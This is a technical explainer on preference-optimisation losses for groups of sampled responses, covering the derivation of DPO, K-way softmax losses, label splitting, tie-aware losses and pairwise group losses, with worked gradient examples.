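# Preference optimisation losses for groups of sampled responses

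## From one preference pair to a group of responses

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which responses are better than others. The model being trained, called the policy (π), assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities, ideally raising them for responses that a judge liked and lowering them for the rest. The loss function determines which probabilities change and by how much. It is a formula that turns the policy's current probabilities and the judgements into a single number, which training reduces.

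*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used loss of this kind. DPO takes responses in pairs, one that the judge preferred and one that it rejected. Developers often have more than two responses, because they sample K responses to the same prompt and have all of them judged. Such a set is called a group when the policy trains on it as a whole. The responses labelled good are the group's positives, and those labelled bad are its negatives.

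### Where groups come from

The judge may be a person, a reward model (a network trained to predict people's judgements as a number) or a program that checks answers. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) collected responses to general instructions from several models and scored them with a reward model. In most of these runs, they labelled the top eight responses positive and the bottom eight negative, then discarded the scores. For mathematics, they sampled responses from the policy itself and checked each final answer by rule, so the proportion of correct answers varied from group to group.

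Researchers collected preferences over groups of responses before DPO. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text. Offering four options rather than two spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more responses. In OpenAI's InstructGPT work, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because comparisons from the same prompt overlap so heavily. Keeping each prompt's pairs together prevented this overfitting and reduced computation, since the model had to process each response only once.

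Rafailov and colleagues also used groups in one experiment, sampling four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings and forming all six possible pairs from each group. Common practice since then has been more wasteful. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Preference Optimization* that standard DPO pipelines keep only the best and worst responses and discard the rest, although these have already been generated and scored.

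### The objective behind the losses

DPO and many of its extensions to groups start from the same objective. Everything below concerns one prompt at a time, so the prompt drops out of the notation. Let r(y) be the reward of response y, and let π_ref be the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The aim is to

maximise  E[r(y)] − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses drawn from the policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The constant α is the reward temperature: a large α keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it chase reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only near the text it learned from, and a policy without a leash tends to collapse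 onto a few high-reward answers.

This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches it in a few lines. Add a multiplier λ for the condition that probabilities sum to one, and differentiate with respect to the probability of a single response. Setting the result to zero gives

r(y) − α · [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

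Solve for log π(y), exponentiate, and collect whatever does not depend on y into one constant:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/α) / Z,  with  Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/α).

The normaliser Z is a sum over every possible response. The best policy, π*, is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Written in terms of π*, the objective is α log Z − α · KL(π ‖ π*), which confirms that no other policy does as well.

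Z is the same for all responses, so it vanishes from any ratio of two of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on that ratio:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/α.

Small differences in reward can have very large effects on the relative probabilities of responses. With α = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that the reference model rated equally. Responses with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever α is. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, and both have the same reward, it is also 15 times as likely at the optimum. The penalty can therefore preserve existing variety among good answers,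 but it doesn't make their probabilities more equal.

### Deriving DPO

The formula for π* is hard to use directly because nobody can sum over all possible responses to get Z. DPO avoids the sum in four steps.

It begins with a model of how judges choose. People disagree: the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore treats a preference as a matter of probability,

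P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid. Equal rewards mean a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Next, turn the formula for π* around so that the reward stands alone:

r(y) = α · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + α · log Z.

Substituting this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model cancels α log Z, because the model depends only on the difference between two rewards and α log Z is the same in both. The resulting preference probability has no normaliser and contains two computable quantities per response, its probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference model.

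Finally, replace the unknown π* with the policy in training. This defines the implicit score

u(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

which is zero when the policy and the reference model agree on a response, positive when the policy has made the response more likely, and negative when it has made it less likely. In this derivation β is simply α under another name, and Rafailov and colleagues write β for both. The two come apart once a loss takes in explicit rewards. Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, so that the preferences in the data become as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for a winner w and a loser l:

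L = −log σ(u_w − u_l).

This is ordinary logistic regression on a difference of scores. It requires no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

The equivalence with the original objective depends on conditions that real data may not fully meet. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a response that people prefer 80% of the time. With only a few comparisons, it may well win all of them. The loss then keeps falling as the gap in scores widens, and the best-fitting policy gives the losing response probability zero at any β, as if there were no KL penalty. This always happens with a pair labelled only once, since one response has won every comparison. Early stopping helps in practice, but minimising the loss no longer leads to the optimum π*.

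A further condition is that the policy can represent the true reward. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), if the policy cannot do this, DPO finds the closest available fit, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. The resulting policy can reverse a preference or earn less reward on average than the model did before training. The choice of pairs can therefore change the final policy as well as the speed of training.

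### A sigmoid is a two-way softmax

Multiply the top and bottom of σ(u_w − u_l) by exp(u_w), and it becomes

exp(u_w) / [exp(u_w) + exp(u_l)].

This is a softmax over two scores: exponentiate each, then divide by the total. Nothing limits the total to two terms. For a group of K responses, the softmax share of response i is

s_i = exp(u_i) / [exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_K)],

and the loss for picking out one winner is

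−log s_w = LSE(u_1, …, u_K) − u_w.

LSE (log-sum-exp) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores. It acts as a soft maximum because it always lies between the largest score and that score plus log K. Lowering this loss means raising the winner's score relative to the soft maximum. With K = 2, the loss is exactly the DPO loss.

Pairwise and K-way losses thus belong to one family, which several groups of researchers have reached in different ways. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model with a four-way softmax over rewards rather than implicit scores. Gupta and colleagues start from a theory of choice in which each response wins with probability proportional to exp(u), and DPO is the case where one response competes against one other. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives a loss for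 K responses with numerical rewards and recovers DPO when K is 2 and α approaches zero.

The example used throughout is a group of four responses to one prompt. A and B are equally good, C is mediocre and D is bad. The judge has labelled A and B positive and C and D negative.

| Response | Label | Reward r | Current score u | exp(u) | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.534 |
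| B | positive | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.197 |
| C | negative | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.197 |
| D | negative | 0 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.072 |

The exponentials add up to 5.09, so the log-sum-exp is 1.63. A response's softmax share compares it with the other three, after correcting for how likely each was under the reference model, so it is not the probability of generating that response. B and C have the same share because the policy has not yet changed either one's probability from its value under the reference model, even though B is as good as A.

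### Reading a gradient

The derivative of a loss with respect to each response's score, ∂L/∂u, shows how training pushes that score. Training moves against the gradient, so the update pushes the score up when the derivative is negative and down when it is positive. The derivative's magnitude is the strength of the push.

For the DPO loss, the derivative is σ(u_w − u_l) − 1 for the winner and the same amount with the opposite sign for the loser. B and C have equal scores, so the sigmoid is 0.5 and the derivatives are −0.5 for B and +0.5 for C. A's score is already 2 higher than D's, so the derivatives shrink to −0.12 for A and +0.12 for D. The derivatives are largest in magnitude for pairs that the policy orders wrongly, and close to zero for pairs that it already orders correctly by a wide margin.

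This weighting matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model without it, raising the winner's log-probability and lowering the loser's, and on summarisation the model produced long strings of the word "when".

In the K-way loss, the derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to u_i is the share s_i. The derivative of the whole loss is therefore s_w − 1 for the winner and s_i for every other response. If A is the winner in the example, the derivatives are −0.466 for A, +0.197 for B, +0.197 for C and +0.072 for D.

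These derivatives describe how the loss acts on each score, but they do not guarantee where the scores end up. The gradient for the model's parameters is the sum, over the group, of each derivative times β times the gradient of that response's log-probability. Because all responses share the same parameters, if A and D have most of their wording in common, an update that raises the score of one tends to raise the other's too.

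### What a common shift leaves open

In both cases the derivatives with respect to the scores sum to zero, because adding the same constant c to every score in the group leaves the loss unchanged. The differences between scores stay the same, and in the softmax the factor exp(c) cancels from the numerator and denominator. The gradient of the loss therefore doesn't push the overall level of the scores up or down.

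This is harmless for a reward model. The InstructGPT team moved the average reward to a convenient value afterwards, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the optimal policy. It matters for implicit scores because they depend on the responses' actual probabilities. With β = 1, lowering all four scores in the example by 1 makes every response, including the good ones, 37% as likely as before, but the loss doesn't change.

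Because probabilities sum to one, the scores of all possible responses cannot drift together, which is why the theory behind DPO picks out a single policy. But a loss on four responses constrains only those four, so their scores can all fall together, and the probability they lose can go to any text outside the group. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the pairwise case as having two probabilities to determine and only one equation relating them.

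*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates the problem with a reference model that has only three options, at probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and training data that compare only the first two. Suppose training brings those two to a ratio of 2 to 1. Their probabilities could then be 0.6 and 0.3, leaving 0.1 for the third option, or 0.2 and 0.1, leaving 0.7. DPO gives both outcomes the same loss, so the outcome depends on the network and the optimiser. In practice, the good responses often lose probability during training. This is called likelihood decline and is covered in a later section.

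### Two choices for every group

A loss for a group of responses must specify which ones to compare and what to do when two of them are good, and the example shows that both choices matter.

B's derivative is −0.5 if its only opponent is C and −0.27 if its only opponent is D, so this good response gets almost twice the push from the harder comparison with C.

The second is about A and B. At the KL-regularised optimum with α = β = 1, each score equals the response's reward plus a constant shared by the group. The current scores of A, C and D already satisfy this with a constant of −1, but B's score is one unit too low. Yet the four-way softmax with A as the winner lowers B's score further, exactly as strongly as it lowers the score of the mediocre C.

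## Turning judgements into labels, including ties

The judge in the example returned the scores 2, 2, 1 and 0. DPO takes a winner and a loser, so the scores have to be converted into pairs before the loss is computed. The loss can't use any information that this conversion discards.

### What each kind of label keeps

| Form of label | The example group | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar rewards | A 2, B 2, C 1, D 0 | nothing the judge reported |
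| Ranking | A = B, then C, then D | the size of each gap |
| Good and bad sets | {A, B} against {C, D} | also the order of C and D |
| Single pair | A over D | also B and C entirely |

Rewards of 2, 2, 1.9 and 0 would give the same ranking, although C would then be nearly as good as B. The Plackett–Luce model, the usual basis for losses on full rankings, also cannot represent ties, so one of A and B must be ranked above the other.

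*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes a single pair as a target distribution that assigns probability 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. That target is the same whether the judge slightly preferred the winner or found the loser useless.

Discarding detail can be reasonable. If the errors in a reward model's scores are larger than the gaps between the positives' scores, the order of the positives is mostly noise. Some judges also don't give a full ranking. A person who picks the best of four responses leaves the other three unranked, and a program that checks final answers only separates correct responses from incorrect ones.

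### Four ways to split a group

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the widest gap, so the label is most likely to be right. When Leng and colleagues used this pairing instead of drawing one positive and one negative at random, the average score over all their benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 58.4 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 50.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model. It made almost no difference for a 4-billion-parameter model trained at the same β (31.8 against 31.7). In the example group, A and B share the top score, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which of them the policy learns from.

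The other common splits keep more responses. One sets the top k against the bottom k, and another sets everything above the group's mean reward against everything below it. Here the top-2 split and the mean split (with a mean of 1.25) both give {A, B} against {C, D}, but they can differ for other rewards. If D's reward were −2 instead of 0, the mean would fall to 0.75 and C would become a positive, although its own reward had not changed. If C's reward were 2, the mean split would correctly put three responses on the good side, while the top-2 split would put one of those three equally good responses on the bad side.

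Both rules can also give opposite labels to responses with nearly equal rewards. If the rewards are 2, 1.3, 1.2 and 0.5, the mean is again 1.25, so B is labelled positive and C negative even though their rewards differ by only 0.1. Once the rewards are discarded, a pairwise loss treats B over C like any other pair with the same implicit scores, however large the other pair's gap in reward.

Noise makes this worse. Suppose the judge's score for each response has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge then reverses a pair with a true gap of 2 about 0.2% of the time, a pair with a gap of 1 about 8% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 about 44% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Real judges also disagree often. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared the labels on 8,000 pairs from a popular preference dataset with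 the verdicts of an independent reward model and found that they differed on 22.9% of the pairs. Neither source is ground truth, but when they differ, at least one must be wrong, unless neither response is better.

Leaving a gap between the two sets is a partial defence. Leng and colleagues discard any prompt where the scores of the two sets overlap at the boundary. A smaller k has a similar effect because it drops the responses in the middle of the group.

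Splitting responses by correctness avoids the choice of threshold, because a rule determines the labels. But the labels are crude. A sound derivation with a mistake in the last line counts as a negative, and a lucky guess counts as a positive. The amount of training signal also varies with the number of correct responses. A group of eight gives 16 comparisons between a positive and a negative if four are correct, seven if one is correct, and none if all are correct.

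All responses in one of these sets have the same label. *Beyond Pairs* (2026), which trains on a graph of preferences, puts such responses in one class and assigns zero loss to comparisons within it. These comparisons therefore don't teach the policy to rank one correct answer above another or to treat the two as equal.

### How common ties are

Ties are common enough to matter. UltraFeedback, a dataset that many DPO experiments use, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, scored by GPT-4. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports identical overall scores in 17.0% of the dataset's 383,000 pairs. Four responses make six pairs, so about one pair per group is tied on average. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) also reports about 17%.

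Guo and colleagues also found that 12.1% of pairs in a binarised subset of UltraFeedback are ties, although the dataset labels a winner in every pair. In one tied pair, both responses correctly answer that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and both score 8.5. The labelled winner differs mainly in word order and in ending with the line "Confidence: 95%". A policy trained on this pair learns to prefer that response, although the judge gave no reason to prefer it.

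People declare ties even more often. In a dataset from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, 29.4% of the verdicts are ties. Cho and colleagues sorted 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with several human verdicts per pair. Most annotators chose a tie in 12% of the pairs, and the annotators disagreed in another 46%.

Developers usually discard tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes two examples. Meta's Llama 3 team kept pairs where one response was better or significantly better and discarded pairs of similar responses. Alibaba's Qwen2 team used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred of several samples, which has much the same effect.

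### Giving ties a probability

The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, so its likelihood cannot represent a tie. Statisticians extended it to ties decades ago, and both of the main extensions carry over to DPO because they depend only on the difference between two rewards, in which the normaliser Z cancels as before. We write d = u₁ − u₂ for the difference in implicit scores.

Rao and Kupper's 1967 version starts from a judge whose perception has a threshold. Bradley–Terry is equivalent to a judge who sees d plus some random error from the logistic distribution, and who picks the first response whenever the sum is above zero. Now let the judge name a winner only if the sum is above τ or below −τ, and declare a tie in between. The two win probabilities become

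P(1 beats 2) = σ(d − τ),  P(2 beats 1) = σ(−d − τ),

and the tie takes what remains. Subtracting both from one and putting everything over a common denominator gives

P(tie) = (e^(2τ) − 1) · σ(d − τ) · σ(−d − τ).

The losses are the negative logarithms:

L_win = −log σ(d − τ)
L_tie = −log σ(d − τ) − log σ(−d − τ) − log(e^(2τ) − 1).

The last term of the tie loss is constant, so its gradient is zero. At τ = 0, ties have probability zero and L_win is the DPO loss.

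Davidson's 1970 version starts from an axiom about choice: the odds of winning should equal the ratio of the two responses' strengths, so that P(1 beats 2)/P(2 beats 1) = e^d. The threshold model breaks this rule. Davidson keeps it and adds that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The three outcomes then have weights e^(d/2), e^(−d/2) and 2ν, where ν sets how common ties are, and dividing by their total gives

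P(1 beats 2) = e^(d/2) / S,  P(tie) = 2ν / S,  with  S = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν.

This is a softmax over three outcomes rather than over responses. Its losses are log S − d/2 for a win and log S − log 2ν for a tie.

Chen and colleagues chose the constants so that two equally good responses tie half the time, which requires e^τ = 3 (τ = 1.10) and ν = 1. The models then give these probabilities:

| Gap d | Rao–Kupper: better wins / tie / worse wins | Davidson: better wins / tie / worse wins |
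|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie falls more slowly as the gap between the two scores grows, so its loss pulls the scores of a tied pair together less strongly when they are far apart.

TODO, the three-way loss of Guo and colleagues, also builds on Rao and Kupper. It uses the L_win and L_tie formulas above with a different constant, τ = 0.5, at which equally good responses tie about 24% of the time.

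The threshold also changes the loss for ordinary wins. The derivative of L_win with respect to the winner's score is σ(d − τ) − 1. When the two scores are equal, this is −0.5 for DPO, −0.62 for TODO and −0.75 at τ = 1.10. The gradient therefore stays large at score gaps where DPO's has already become small, as if the winner had to win by a margin. Any comparison with DPO has to separate this effect from the benefit of including ties.

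### Experiments with tied pairs

Chen and colleagues deliberately constructed tied pairs. For Chinese–English translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them against a human reference with BLEURT, an automatic metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two distinct translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, so half of the data were ties. They did the same for French–English on a smaller scale. Summaries of forum posts had no scores, so they first trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each prompt as tied.

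Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO, with the marginally better response as the winner, lowered quality at nearly every distance from the reference model. This supports the common practice of discarding ties. With either tie-aware loss, a policy trained with the tied pairs included reached about the same quality as DPO on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model.

Discarding ties keeps bad labels out of the data, but it doesn't make the policy indifferent between responses of almost equal quality. On held-out tied translations, at β = 0.1, a policy trained only on clear pairs had an average margin close to zero (0.7), but the standard deviation was 13.2. A margin of that size means near-certainty under Bradley–Terry, so the policy had strong preferences, in both directions, between translations of almost equal quality. Training on the tied pairs as well reduced the standard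 deviation to 1.3 with the Rao–Kupper loss and 2.0 with Davidson's.

Guo and colleagues varied the share of ties in a dataset fixed at 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, so each added tie replaced a clear preference. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that GPT-4 Turbo marked out of ten.

| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
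|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

Guo and colleagues present these results as a consistent win for TODO, which is nearly right, since DPO leads only in the last Llama row, by 0.02. The results are much weaker evidence that including ties helps. On Mistral, TODO scores highest with no ties, and its lead over DPO shrinks from 0.28 to 0.10 as ties are added, so that lead must come mainly from the margin in L_win. On Llama 3, the best score comes with 20% ties, but the scores vary too irregularly for this to be strong evidence.

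Training can diverge if the threshold τ is too large. Guo and colleagues found little change in results for τ between 0.1 and 0.5, but at 0.8 training diverged on UltraFeedback without ties, and at 1.2 it diverged on three of their four datasets. Yet Chen and colleagues used 1.10. One difference is that their β was mostly far larger than the 0.01 used in the TODO runs. The threshold applies to implicit scores, so τ = 1.10 corresponds to a gap of 11 in log-probability ratios when β is 0.1 and a gap of 110 when β is 0.01.

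Both losses assume that somebody has marked the ties, but Cho and colleagues try to do without those marks. Their method compares the policy's current margin on each pair with a running average to weigh up whether the label is right, reversed or a tie, and mixes three losses accordingly. When they replaced 30% of the training pairs with exact ties, the method's win rate against DPO on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%, as judged by a reward model. But the method barely separated ties from ordinary pairs, giving "tie" an average weight of 0.094 for the injected ties and 0.084 for ordinary pairs. On unaltered data, removing the tie option lowered performance by 1.4 points on average, while removing the option to reverse a label lowered it by 7.4. Reversed labels seem to be the bigger problem in ordinary data, and a policy's own margin looks like a poor substitute for a judge who can declare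 a tie.

### What a tie label means

The tie losses are lowest when d = 0, where the two responses have equal implicit scores but not necessarily equal probabilities. If a tie is learned perfectly, the trained model keeps the reference model's probability ratio between the two responses, as the KL-regularised optimum does when their rewards are equal.

In the example, A's score is 1 and B's is 0, although the judge rated them equally. The available treatments of ties affect this pair very differently, but B's derivative is always the same size as A's with the opposite sign.

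| Treatment of A and B | Derivative for A |
|---|---|
| DPO with A as the winner | −0.27 |
| DPO with B as the winner | +0.73 |
| Pair left out | 0 |
| Davidson tie, ν = 1 | +0.12 |
| DPO with a 50% label | +0.23 |
| Rao–Kupper tie, τ = 1.10 | +0.37 |
| TODO tie, τ = 0.5 | +0.44 |

The treatments with a positive derivative close the gap between A and B, while DPO with A as the winner widens it. Conservative DPO uses the 50% label, averaging the losses for the two possible orders weighted by their probabilities. Its derivative of +0.23 is also the average of the first two rows, so DPO on tied pairs with random winners would close the gap too, if each pair came back often enough with a newly drawn winner each time. But in most datasets each pair has one fixed label.

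*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that conservative DPO makes unnecessary updates when it closes the gap in scores between two equally good responses. Its own loss multiplies the difference in scores by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the first response is better. At p = 0.5 the gradient is zero, so the pair has no effect on training. Equal scores are a reasonable target if several annotators looked closely and found no difference, but there is little reason to move the policy if 50% only means that nobody knows which response is better.

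A tie also doesn't indicate how good the answers are, and L_tie is the same for two excellent answers as for two useless ones. Like the DPO loss, it doesn't change when both scores rise or fall by the same amount. Labelling A and B as positives means that each should score above C and D, but leaves open how A and B compare with each other. A judge who thinks A and B are equally good and both better than the rest therefore needs both kinds of label. A later section covers how a loss treats two positives in one softmax.

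Nath and colleagues use a loss that treats ties between good responses differently from ties between bad ones. It has no reference model and combines a likelihood term that raises the winner's probability, a pairwise comparison, and a penalty that lowers the loser's probability. The active terms depend on GPT-4's scores on UltraFeedback. If two responses have about the same score and both reach 7 out of 10, only the likelihood term remains. If both are below 4, only the penalty remains. Tied good responses are still not treated quite equally, because the likelihood term applies only to the one that the dataset lists as the winner.

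### Good by different criteria

Two responses can have the same total score but very different ratings on individual qualities. UltraFeedback's overall score is a weighted combination of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Suppose response a scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and response b scores 1 and 3. Both total 4, so they are tied if the judge reports only totals.

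*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often separate criteria favour different responses. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different responses in 53.83% of pairs, so discarding every conflicting pair would remove more than half the dataset. In HelpSteer, which covers more general qualities, 11.86% of pairs had some conflict among three criteria and 17.94% among five.

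The obvious way to combine two criteria is to compute a DPO loss for each and add them with weights w and 1 − w. Li and colleagues describe the two losses as opposites when the criteria disagree about a pair. More exactly, they are −log σ(d) and −log σ(−d), and the derivative of their weighted sum with respect to d is σ(d) − w. With equal weights the minimum is at d = 0, the same as for a 50% label. Training therefore treats the conflict as a tie, and the policy learns to keep a and b in their old proportions without learning what was good about either.

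Li and colleagues trained on equal-sized subsets in which the two criteria conflicted on 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs. They used two more elaborate methods, one of which trains a model per criterion and averages the models' parameters. More conflict gave worse results on both criteria. At 90%, the parameter-averaging method was hardly better than the model before alignment. With low-conflict data, however, changing the weights on the criteria moved the model over a narrower range of trade-offs.

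Their remedy is to find a third response c that beats both a and b on every criterion, for instance one that scores 4 and 4. They call c Pareto-optimal. That term usually means that an outcome cannot improve in one respect without getting worse in another, which is a separate condition from beating both a and b on every criterion. The pairs "c over a" and "c over b" contain no conflict, however the criteria are weighted.

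To obtain c, they train one model per criterion with DPO. They sample new responses from mixtures of these models, then have the models criticise and revise each one. They keep a candidate only if its implicit rewards exceed those of both originals on every criterion and on several weighted mixtures. If more than one qualifies, they choose the one with the highest average. A further round of DPO on the new pairs, with an added likelihood term for c, improved the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on BeaverTails by an average of 2.1 and 3.0.

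The filter is weak because it relies on the implicit rewards of models that learned from the original labels, so a response that exploits their mistakes can pass as better on every criterion. Where separate scores from an outside judge are available, applying the same test to those is safer, and a large enough group may already contain a response that passes.

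## Comparing responses in pairs

The example group has four positive–negative pairs: A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. For a positive i and a negative j, the DPO loss is

ℓ_ij = −log σ(u_i − u_j).

The pairwise losses for groups all start from this formula. They differ in which pairs they use and whether they average the losses or the scores.

### Four pairwise losses

The cheapest option draws one positive and one negative at random and ignores the rest of the group. Another picks the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. The all-pairs loss averages ℓ_ij over every positive–negative pair. The mean-margin loss first averages the scores within each set, giving ū_P for the positives and ū_N for the negatives, and then compares the two averages once. With m positives and n negatives:

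| Loss | Formula | Derivative for a positive i |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | ℓ_ij for a random i and j | σ(u_i − u_j) − 1 if drawn, otherwise 0 |
| Best against worst | ℓ_ij for the highest and lowest reward | σ(u_i − u_j) − 1 if i is the best, otherwise 0 |
| All pairs | (1/mn) · Σ_i Σ_j ℓ_ij | (1/mn) · Σ_j [σ(u_i − u_j) − 1] |
| Mean margin | −log σ(ū_P − ū_N) | (1/m) · [σ(ū_P − ū_N) − 1] |

In the example group, the derivatives are:

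| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair, if the draw is B and C | 0 | −0.500 | +0.500 | 0 |
| Best against worst, with A as the best | −0.119 | 0 | 0 | +0.119 |
| All pairs | −0.097 | −0.192 | +0.192 | +0.097 |
| Mean margin | −0.134 | −0.134 | +0.134 | +0.134 |

In the all-pairs row, A's two comparisons contribute −0.269 (against C) and −0.119 (against D), and dividing their sum by four gives −0.097. B's two comparisons contribute −0.5 and −0.269, and the same calculation gives −0.192.

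The all-pairs loss never requires the policy to prefer one good response to another, because none of its terms contains two good responses. If A and B are both good, the derivative of the loss with respect to A's score depends only on that score and the negatives' scores, so changing B's score doesn't affect it.

B gets a larger push than A because both are compared with the same negatives and B has the lower score. Against any given negative, 1 − σ(u_i − u_j) grows as u_i falls, so the lowest-scoring positive always gets the strongest push up. Likewise, the highest-scoring negative gets the strongest push down. The gap between A and B therefore tends to narrow, which is desirable if the two responses are equally good. It is less desirable when a mediocre answer has a reward just above the mean but the lowest score among the positives, because that answer then gets the strongest push up.

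### Averaging the scores first

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces the mean-margin loss, which treats a set of responses as one object. The probability of generating a set is the product of its members' probabilities. The loss uses their geometric mean instead, so that larger sets are not automatically less likely, and taking the logarithm turns this mean into an average of scores.

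The method is meant for preferences that exist only between sets of responses. If a user asks for a random number, 3 is no better than 5, but a varied set of answers is better than a set full of sevens. After training on such sets, the mean-margin version spread its answers more evenly than ordinary DPO on 80% of test prompts.

Averaging works less well when the individual responses are good or bad in themselves. Suppose A's score rises to 4 and B's falls to −3. The positives still average 0.5, so the mean-margin loss stays at 0.31, although B now scores below both negatives. The all-pairs loss rises from 0.36 to 1.30. Because −log σ is convex, the mean-margin loss never exceeds the all-pairs loss, and the difference between them comes from variation in scores within each group, which the averages hide.

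Averaging helps with noisy labels. Wang and colleagues took positives from a 70-billion-parameter model and negatives from an 8-billion-parameter one, without checking that each response deserved its label. To see why averaging helps here, suppose both models' rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the larger model's mean is 0.5 higher. The larger model's response then has the higher reward in 64% of single pairs, but its average over five responses is higher than the smaller model's 79% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the mean-margin loss beat single pairs on these labels. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4o relabelled the data, and they recommend single pairs for clean labels.

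### Pairs within the same set

A group of K responses has K(K−1)/2 pairs. If a group of 16 splits evenly into positives and negatives, 64 of its 120 pairs match a positive with a negative, and the other 56 compare two positives or two negatives. A developer who has a full ranking can train on all 120 pairs, but must then choose a winner even when two responses are nearly tied.

In the example, this adds a preference for C over D, which matches their rewards, and a comparison of A with B, whose rewards are tied. The table shows how breaking the tie arbitrarily affects the averaged derivatives.

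| Pairs used | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four positive–negative pairs | −0.097 | −0.192 | +0.192 | +0.097 |
| All six, A ranked above B | −0.110 | −0.083 | +0.083 | +0.110 |
| All six, B ranked above A | +0.057 | −0.250 | +0.083 | +0.110 |

If A ranks first, the upward push on B falls by more than half. If B ranks first, the loss pushes A down, although no response in the group is better than A. However, ranked pairs use the difference between C and D, which is lost when the group is split into two unordered sets. LiPO-λ, a ranking loss covered in the next section, keeps the ranked pairs but gives little weight to those with nearly equal labels.

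### Why all pairs are less noisy than a random pair

The all-pairs gradient is what the random-pair gradient would be if the luck of the draw averaged out. Let g_pair be the gradient of the model's parameters from a random pair, and g_all the gradient of the all-pairs loss. Once the group is fixed, each pair has probability 1/mn, so

E[g_pair | group] = (1/mn) · Σ_i Σ_j ∇ℓ_ij = g_all.

Averaged over groups, the two gradients therefore have the same mean, μ. Now split the deviation of the random-pair gradient from this mean into two parts:

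g_pair − μ = (g_pair − g_all) + (g_all − μ).

Square both sides and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because within a fixed group the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero. This leaves

E‖g_pair − μ‖² = E‖g_all − μ‖² + E‖g_pair − g_all‖².

The last term cannot be negative, so the all-pairs gradient never has higher variance. The variances are equal only if every pair within a group gives the same gradient. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellisation, and Leng and colleagues use it to explain why training on groups helps.

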